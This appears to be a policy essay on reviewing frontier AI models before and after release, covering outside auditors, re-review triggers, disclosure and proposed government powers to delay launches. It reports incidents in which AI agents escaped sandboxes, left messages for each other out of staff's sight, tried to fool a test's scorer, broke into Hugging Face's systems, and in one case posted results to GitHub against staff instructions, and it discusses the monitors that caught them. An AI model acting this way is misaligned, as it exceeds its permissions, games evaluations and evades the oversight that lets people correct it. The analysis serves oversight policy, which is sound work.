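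Anthropic has since given its outside reviewers more access. Neely (2026) reported in October, in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, that six METR staff were getting access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require redactions in categories set beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Another organisation, SecureBio, is reviewing the biosecurity chapter of Anthropic's risk reports.

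Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases until the company dismissed her and two other safety researchers, within days of publishing the guidelines. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and warned that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

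OpenAI described the work of its four embedded assessors as "complementing our safety cases", according to thezvi. One of them, Apollo, will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.

Critics think the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This access matters because a safety case contains only the problems its authors chose to include. QinetiQ could have found the Nimrod's open hazards by reading BAE's reports,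 but an assessor at OpenAI could read every document it received and still miss a problem that employees had discussed only among themselves.

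## When should the review take place, and what should trigger a new one?

Most duties to report on a model begin when the developer releases it, but a model can do harm before then. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Copies of the models ran as agents, carrying out tasks step by step with software tools, and each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale, took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, carried out most of the attack.

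OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **Late May:** Agents in training got onto the internet without permission and left messages for each other on an internal system. An OpenAI team noticed some of this.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to a cyber test. The staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal system. They repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on July 7.
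- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **July 19 to 21:** Another alert led OpenAI to the agents. It linked them to the break-in on July 20, told Hugging Face and went public the next day.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

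Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. A review of the test itself might have led to removing those tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. But to measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Its monitors of the models' reasoning did not cover these tests. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board. Staff fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests two days later, with models that had already shown they would look for a way out of the sandbox.

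Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI provided the account of those warnings, since Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier training incidents or how the company investigated. The account is still fairly credible because it makes OpenAI look bad.

### The pauses that followed

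OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says staff checked other research work case by case before it could restart. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

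Then, on September 20, an OpenAI model in training got past a filter onto the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25 it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so at least some of the work must have resumed.

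OpenAI noticed the September escape much faster. Its monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they reached the internet.

OpenAI also replayed the July activity with its new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That was an easy test, because OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to improve its monitoring. The September case is better evidence because it was new, though one catch doesn't show how many escapes the monitors miss.

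### Is public release the moment of danger?

A review before public release would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. Even a perfect review of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol could still have missed the danger, because the copies in OpenAI's tests ran with fewer safeguards. Agents in those tests reached the internet on July 8, the same day Axios reported that the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a public launch.

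OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Developers remove such protections for tests, so the most dangerous version of a model may exist only inside the company. An earlier review usually means more of this testing, and the tests then need their own review.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes other risks that begin before release. An employee could misuse a version that lacks safeguards, or an outsider could steal it. A model that writes much of a company's code could also sabotage research in ways that are hard to notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the break-in to a test flight crashing into people who weren't passengers.

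Release still matters a great deal, because most criminals can't use a model until a company offers it, and a fault that occurs once in a million conversations may never appear when only a few hundred employees use the model. The July agents took credentials and private code, but nobody reported deaths or injuries. The incidents are a reason to add earlier reviews without relaxing the one before launch.

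METR compared safety frameworks and found that companies typically already planned tests during training, as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but OpenAI says its newer governance framework covers released models and only some risks from models it uses internally.

### What a developer can know at each point

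| Review point | Evidence that can exist | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Planned computing power and data; results from smaller runs and earlier models | What the finished model can do |
| Before a dangerous test | Attacks on the sandbox; the model's behaviour in training | Whether the model can find a flaw that the staff missed |
| Before internal use | Tests of abilities and behaviour; replays of earlier work | How the model behaves over days of real work |
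| Before partner access | Records of internal use; some outside tests | What happens with the partners' tools and data |
| Before public release | Partners' experience; long attacks on the safeguards | What millions of people will try |
| Before publishing weights | All of this, plus tests of retrained versions without safeguards | What later methods will add |

At the first point, the company has only a forecast, but it can decide what to measure during the run, how often, and which results would make it stop. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it kept its largest run on hold while it tested its safeguards and the models' behaviour in smaller runs.

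A review before internal use can draw on more information, but it can still miss important faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

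The tests OpenAI ran before internal use had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole tasks and replayed some of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI takes this as support for releasing models gradually, but gradual release protects outsiders only if the model stays contained. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, yet other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This was harmless, but it would not have been if the post had contained a stolen password.

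The partner stage involves people who don't work for the developer. In the United States, it follows the government's early access period, which lasts up to 30 days. Each later review should use the findings from the previous stage, but staff may have no time to act on them if the company has already fixed a launch date.

### What should reopen a determination

A change to a model, its safeguards, its tools or its users can make the evidence behind a determination irrelevant.

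**Further training.** Training can give a model new abilities or bad habits. In one of the training runs for the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A newer version can also be worse at staying within its permissions, as GPT-6.1 Astra was.

**New tools or more time** to work on a task should trigger a new review. Internet access and a programming tool might let a model break into a server, which it couldn't do if it could only answer questions. The harder the research model's tasks were and the longer it reasoned about them, the more likely it was to join the message board.

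Removing safeguards that cut a model's dangerous tendency 100-fold can increase that tendency by the same factor. Before they are removed, someone should decide whether the sandbox is strong enough for the model without them.

Wider access can call for a new review even when the model hasn't changed, because a risk that was acceptable for staff may be unacceptable for the public. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one task out of 100,000. If 2,000 employees each give it five tasks a week, the company can expect one such action every ten weeks. If 50 million customers use it at the same rate, the company can expect 2,500 a week.

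A newly found weakness should trigger a new review. The July 5 takeover should have reopened the decision to run the tests. OpenAI repaired the software, but that fixed only one flaw, and the takeover was also evidence about what the models would try next. The review therefore has to cover the model's behaviour as well as the software flaw.

A developer can reopen a decision without repeating the whole review. If it gives a model a calendar tool, it can test what the model might do with calendars and reuse its earlier biology results. Giving internet access to a model that is good at hacking calls for a much more extensive review. The developer should pause the changed use until the review is finished, because the review gives no protection before then.

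### How companies and laws define a substantial change

Early safety frameworks used increases in computing power to decide when to test a model again. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post on the first version of the company's framework in 2023, describes a rule requiring tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's first policy allowed a fourfold increase in effective compute between tests.

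*A brief assessment of OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* argued that the shorter interval was wiser. It cited research in which the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less, so a developer that tested only at every fourfold increase might not detect it until it had fully emerged.

Later definitions rely more on judgement:

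| Rule | What calls for a new review or report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A change, such as significant new features or publishing the weights, that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy, since replaced | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements to the model and its use |
| The EU's Code of Practice | A material change in abilities, tools or use, a serious incident, or other grounds to doubt the original justification; for a developer's most capable models, generally also every six months |
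| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified" version, as the developer's own framework defines it |

The Code covers the most triggers. It also requires developers to update the Model Report before deliberately making a change that undermines the old justification. California's definition is the weakest because developers can write it to suit their release schedules.

A compute rule is easy to check, but it would probably have missed the July danger because the research model was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model differed in its training in persistence and cooperation, its missing safeguards and its way out of the sandbox. A rule based on judgement can cover all of these, but only if someone inside the company is willing to call a change substantial when that will delay a launch.

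A developer could use both a fixed list of triggers and an expiry date. Changes on the list, such as giving the model internet access or removing a safeguard, would always lead to at least a short review. The expiry date would ensure that small changes that build up over time are also reviewed.

### Who should be told, and how early?

The right time to notify people depends on what they can do with the information.

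Hugging Face needed to know at once that OpenAI's models were behind the attack on its systems. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks' notice if OpenAI had investigated and warned it then.

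The law may not have required any report to the authorities. According to Mackenzie Arnold, a policy lawyer quoted in Transformer, the break-in seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the California, New York or Illinois laws. California's confidential summaries of internal risk can arrive months later, and one adviser reviews them. In August a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

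Governments could also learn about a model before it exists. In January 2025 Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed that companies share, publicly or with trusted bodies such as their home governments:

- when training should begin and end, and how much computing power it will use;
- what the training data contain, such as biological sequences;
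- what the company expects the model to be able to do, and whether it may approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor the model during training;
- where the computers are, who owns them and how the company protects them;
- who will test the model, and how much time and support they will get.

Belfield based this on the promises sixteen companies made in Seoul to assess risks before and during training and to share details with governments. He gave three main reasons. Government testers could have staff ready when training finished, and cyber agencies could help protect the model from theft. Officials could compare the expected abilities with the planned data and computing power, and ask questions if they didn't match. They could also check later whether the testers had received the time the company promised.

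He answered the objection about cost convincingly. A company planning an enormous training run already knows its dates, computers and testing plans, and writing them down costs little compared with the run itself.

Secrecy is harder to handle, because a rival that knows when training ends can guess the release date, and details of a data centre's defences would help an attacker. Belfield suggested that a company publicly state whether its security is adequate and give the details only to the government. For commercial secrets, he mostly left the amount of disclosure to be decided item by item. Governments can also leak or lose the information they hold, so they should ask only for what they will use.

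The EU's early notification now covers a small part of this, since officials learn from it that a model will cross the compute threshold. The most useful addition would probably be the monitoring plan. In July, an official could have found the gap without seeing the model by asking OpenAI which tests its monitors covered.

The public can generally wait longer than officials to be told, but OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub incident, according to Transformer. In the meantime, other developers were training similar models and could have used the warning.

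### Why open weights need a longer view

After a developer publishes a model's weights, every trigger for a new review can still occur, but the developer can't act on any of them. The determination therefore has to cover versions that other people could plausibly make, including ones without the instructions and software that reduced attacks 100-fold in OpenAI's experiments.

The review also has to account for later improvements in tools and methods. Suppose a skilled team spends three months retraining a model, and the result scores 35% on a test where 50% would indicate a serious danger. If better tools and methods then add five percentage points a year, the model will reach 50% in three years. A company that hosts the model could approve it for six months and then test it again, but a company that publishes the weights has to decide now whether the risk three years later is acceptable,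 and its estimate of five points a year may be badly wrong.

The danger doesn't necessarily grow every year, because defenders also get better tools and an old model adds little risk once everyone has a more capable one. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. That would reduce the effect of any one release, but it would also give hospitals and small companies less time to repair their systems before criminals have such a model.

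A developer can gather better evidence by hosting the model first and publishing the weights months later. In the meantime, it can watch how people use the model and pay outside teams to retrain it and remove its safeguards. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait or work under supervision on the developer's computers. The delay may not be worth it for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but it matters more for one close to a threshold, because the developer can't withdraw the weights after publishing them.

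## Should a government be able to delay or stop a release?

A developer that finds a danger in time can postpone its own launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It is harder when the developer wants to go ahead and officials think it shouldn't. In two such cases in the summer of 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to wait and used export controls against Anthropic. Legislators and campaigners in Washington and London have proposed clearer powers, ranging from seeing the developer's evidence to refusing the release.

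### What each proposal would allow

**Disclosure and audit.** The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, would mainly give the government better information. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew the bill from the broader Great American AI Act.

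The auditors would be government-licensed private companies called Independent Verification Organizations. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

By November Trahan was reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

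**Notice with a waiting period.** A Senate bill would have given the government 45 days of access to a model, but opponents blocked it in late September. The value of a waiting period depends on what officials can do when it ends. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A review that needed 60 days but was allowed only 45 would therefore delay the launch without producing a finding in time.

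Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune led separate talks on an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The senators had not agreed on a bill, so it is unclear how much power it would have given the government.

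**An order to halt.** Under this approach, a release goes ahead unless an official intervenes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give the Commerce Secretary this power. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. If the developer publishes the weights before the auditor reports the risk, the order would come too late to stop the release. Anthropic's draft bill would give the decision to a court instead.

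A British parliamentary committee has proposed a much fuller version. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. They include the lack of required safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could:

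- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit a deployment;
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims before deployment, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and repeat the assessment after a material change to the system. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Chauncey Starr wanted a similar separation of roles.

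Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 7 comes close to requiring approval before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before release, MeriTalk reported. It is less clear who would stop a developer that failed its audit.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would ban developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach in the tests.

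Third Way's proposal is the strictest of the American ones. CAISI or licensed private auditors would have to review every frontier model before its public release, and the law would ban the release of any model that failed. That ban is a veto, even if experts exercise it under published rules, though Sexton writes that the aim is not to give the government a standing veto.

### Where the proposals stand after the midterms

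Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that the present Congress doesn't pass will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Power over a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, with an emergency order to suspend | Not passed; Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte |
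| Senate bill for 45 days of access | Time to examine the model | Blocked in September |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | Not agreed | Stalled; Cruz hopes for agreement in the next Congress |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No deployment without taking part in federal tests | No vote seems to have taken place |
| Cantwell's framework | Independent audits before release | An outline; Cantwell may chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January |
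| Third Way's vetting | No release without passing | A think tank's proposal |
| UK committee's regulator | Can delay, prohibit or suspend | Government reply normally due by mid-January |

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump's opposition to regulation made consensus hard to reach.

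The election changed the majority in Congress but not the president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that a bill needs 60 senators to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. If every Democrat voted for the bill, it would still need four Republican senators to get through the Senate, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto.

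Wiblin thinks the incoming Congress would struggle to override a veto of a strong bill. He is more hopeful about incident reporting, whistleblower protections and possibly "kill switches". In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also sees bipartisan support for mandatory risk-management rules, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive AI legislation and that Cruz says he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. Disclosure and audit requirements therefore look much more likely to become law than approval before release.

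In Britain, the committee chaired by Liam Byrne can only make recommendations. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI needed control at every level, transparency, independent verification and a focus on public benefit. Byrne, who published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), thought these principles echoed his report, but none of them is a power to stop a release. In September the government had rejected a ban on superintelligence supported by more than 70 MPs and peers (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

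Burnham's main plan is for the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The committee also wants an international agreement, but it doesn't want Britain to wait for one before acting at home.

### Why a developer's own decision may not be enough

A company can lose only what it has, while the harm to other people may be much larger. Suppose a release would earn a company $500 million and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release would be a net loss for society. But if the company is worth $20 billion, bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount. Its expected loss is then $200 million, and the release looks profitable. The company would therefore still have an incentive to release the model even if the law made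 it liable for all the damage.

Outsiders may already be harmed in some of these ways. Burnham said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. He also said attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which took some services offline. His figures show a growing problem but don't include which models were used, so they are weak evidence that a review before release would have stopped the attacks.

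Competition makes the problem worse. Two companies might both prefer a month of extra testing, yet each may release early because it expects the other to. A rule that binds both lets them wait without losing customers to each other. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading laboratories had said intervention was needed. In an essay that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed testing, auditing and measures to manage the pace of development, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Companies may ask for rules that suit them, but their support for limits on their own speed is still notable.

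Developers told the British committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but each company decides for itself what counts as unsafe. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may be necessary, but an official who can delay a launch can insist on seeing the missing evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

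### Objections and replies

**Lost benefits.** When a government delays or stops a release, people who could have used a better model have to do without it. Patients may wait longer for a treatment the model would have helped find, and programmers may leave security flaws unfixed. Regulators can be very slow. In June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years.

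The loss from a short delay is smaller than it first appears, because customers still have the previous model. Sexton also wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, so the people with the most urgent use don't have to wait. This doesn't help if a review planned for one month takes a year.

An administration could use this power to delay models from companies it dislikes and approve those from companies it favours. Sexton points to the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which came after another company gave a tip to officials who had not taken part in earlier evaluations. He doubts that OpenAI would have been treated the same way, given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

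That comparison is hypothetical, so it can't prove bias. It does show that refusing to create a legal power doesn't prevent arbitrary decisions, because officials can use other laws or informal pressure. A law with clear criteria would let the company hold officials to those criteria, but a badly written one would make favouritism easier because officials would no longer need to stretch an export rule.

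The Associated Press reports that the American testing centre, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Sexton puts the centre's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million. On either estimate, a new duty to approve every frontier model would demand far more expertise than the centre has.

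Congress could provide the budget in one vote, or charge developers a fee as it does drug companies. Hiring is harder because the companies under review want the same specialists. Licensed outside evaluators would help, though many depend on those companies for work. It would make sense to build up the staff before giving them a long list of models to approve.

**Incumbents could capture the review process.** A $10 million review would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue only 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million in revenue 10%. Large companies can also lobby for standards that match what they already do. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay their own auditors, and Sexton warns that the auditors could become rubber stamps.

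A high threshold reduces the burden on small companies, since few of them train models near the frontier. The government could also assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, so that developers couldn't reward lenient auditors. Large companies could still influence the standards, which is a reason to let researchers and smaller competitors comment before officials adopt them.

**Foreign developers.** The UK committee acknowledges that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could stop a company from offering a model to British customers, but a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a British hospital. The regulator also could not recall a Chinese open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

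An American law would cover more frontier models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. It could also cover foreign models that businesses offer in the United States. But if a foreign rival published an equally dangerous model during the delay, the review would prevent much less harm. The case for stopping a release is therefore strongest when the model is well ahead of anything available elsewhere.

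### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which means stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein* that encryption source code could be protected speech and that the government's licensing rules for exporting it were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules.

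Two years later, in *Corley*, another appeals court agreed that computer code was speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could use the same reasoning to uphold limits on a model that helps people make weapons.

Neither case settles whether model weights are speech. A company that publishes weights for anyone to study has a better claim to be speaking than one that sells access to a service. The constitutional objection is therefore likely to be strongest for open weights, which is also where review before release matters most.

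Courts have occasionally allowed prior restraint when the danger was extreme. In March 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information and made the order useless.

Congress would also need to grant the power clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for some decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency that tried to require AI licences under a general commerce law would probably face the same objection.

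Congress also cannot simply give a private auditor the final decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. In 2025 it allowed a private body to help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency remained in charge. Sexton dislikes that the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, but these rulings are a good reason to keep an official in that role.

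### When is a delay worth it?

A delay is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the review finds and prevents a serious harm, *H* is the cost of that harm and *D* is the cost of the delay. The chance *p* has two parts. The model has to be dangerous enough to cause the harm if released at once, and the review has to find the danger and lead someone to fix it or stop the release.

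As an invented example, suppose the harm would cost $100 billion, the model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing it, and each day of delay costs $10 million in lost benefits. The expected harm is then $1 billion. Suppose also that reviewers can do little in a week, a lot in a month and only slightly more after that.

| Length of review | Chance that it prevents the harm, if the model is dangerous | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net result |
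|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | $50 million | $70 million | −$20 million |
| 30 days | 50% | $500 million | $300 million | +$200 million |
| 90 days | 70% | $700 million | $900 million | −$200 million |
| 180 days | 75% | $750 million | $1.8 billion | −$1.05 billion |

Only the 30-day review is worth having. The week-long review is too short to find much, so its burdens outweigh its benefits.

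If the chance that the model would cause the harm is 0.1%, none of the four reviews is worthwhile. If it is 10%, all four are, and the 90-day review is the best. The 30-day review becomes worthwhile at a chance of 0.6%.

Economists might get the daily cost of delay wrong by a factor of three and the cost of the harm by a factor of ten. The chance of harm is far more uncertain. The two estimates in the biological weapon example differed by a factor of five million. Whether a delay is justified therefore usually depends most on the estimated chance of harm.

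This favours a quick check of every frontier model, with a longer wait only when the results approach a threshold for dangerous capability. A model clearly no better at biology or hacking than those already on sale would rarely justify a month's delay.

The quality of the review matters too. If officials lack the skill to find a danger or the power to act on it, *p* is zero unless the developer chooses to act. When *p* is zero, the wait isn't justified, however large the potential harm.

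A government can also reduce the cost of a delay by giving hospitals, software companies and other defenders early access. If this preserves 60% of the benefit, a 30-day delay costs $120 million instead of $300 million, and the review becomes worthwhile at a 0.24% chance of harm. But if one review in 20 wrongly holds up a safe model for another 60 days, the average cost rises by $30 million.

The calculation counts every dollar equally, but the people who would gain from an early release are often not the people an attack would harm. A government could reasonably give more weight to deaths than to lost sales, which would make longer delays easier to justify.

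### How to limit abuse of the power

The government should publish its criteria for delaying a release, so that developers know before training which abilities could lead to a delay and what evidence would end it. Defining the terms will take work. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that one proposed framework used "severe risk" without defining it. It also noted that "reportable cyber incident" still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed a law on reporting such incidents. Congress could start with a few specific dangers and add others later.

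**Deadlines.** A deadline prevents officials from blocking a product by never deciding. Sexton proposes that any decision to block or release a model should be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. If the agency missed the deadline for a hosted model, the company could release it, because the government could still order the company to switch it off. Allowing release after a missed deadline is dangerous for open weights near a threshold, so the hold should continue until someone decides, and the company should be able to go to court quickly if officials stall.

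**Written reasons** would make unequal treatment easier to spot. If the agency blocked one company's model over a weakness and cleared another's with the same weakness, it would have to explain the difference. It could give secret details to the company and the court and publish a summary. The British committee similarly wants companies, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them.

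**Appeal to a court** matters most when the agency is wrong or acting in bad faith. The export control law that the US government used against Anthropic is largely exempt from the ordinary rules for court review of agency decisions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A new law should not copy that exemption.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must carry the burden of proof, hold a film only briefly and make sure that the exhibitor gets a prompt decision from a judge. These rules are a useful guide for AI. Congress could give an agency 30 days to review a model. To hold it any longer, the agency would have to give written reasons and persuade a judge within another 14 days. The developer would then have the judge's answer within 44 days of submitting the model.

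The judge would need technical advisers who don't work for the agency or the developer, and a way to examine classified evidence in private. Even then, most judges would be reluctant to overrule officials who warned of a biological attack. A court is better at catching an official who ignored the criteria, or treated two similar companies differently, than at deciding whether a model's chance of causing a disaster is 0.1% or 1%.
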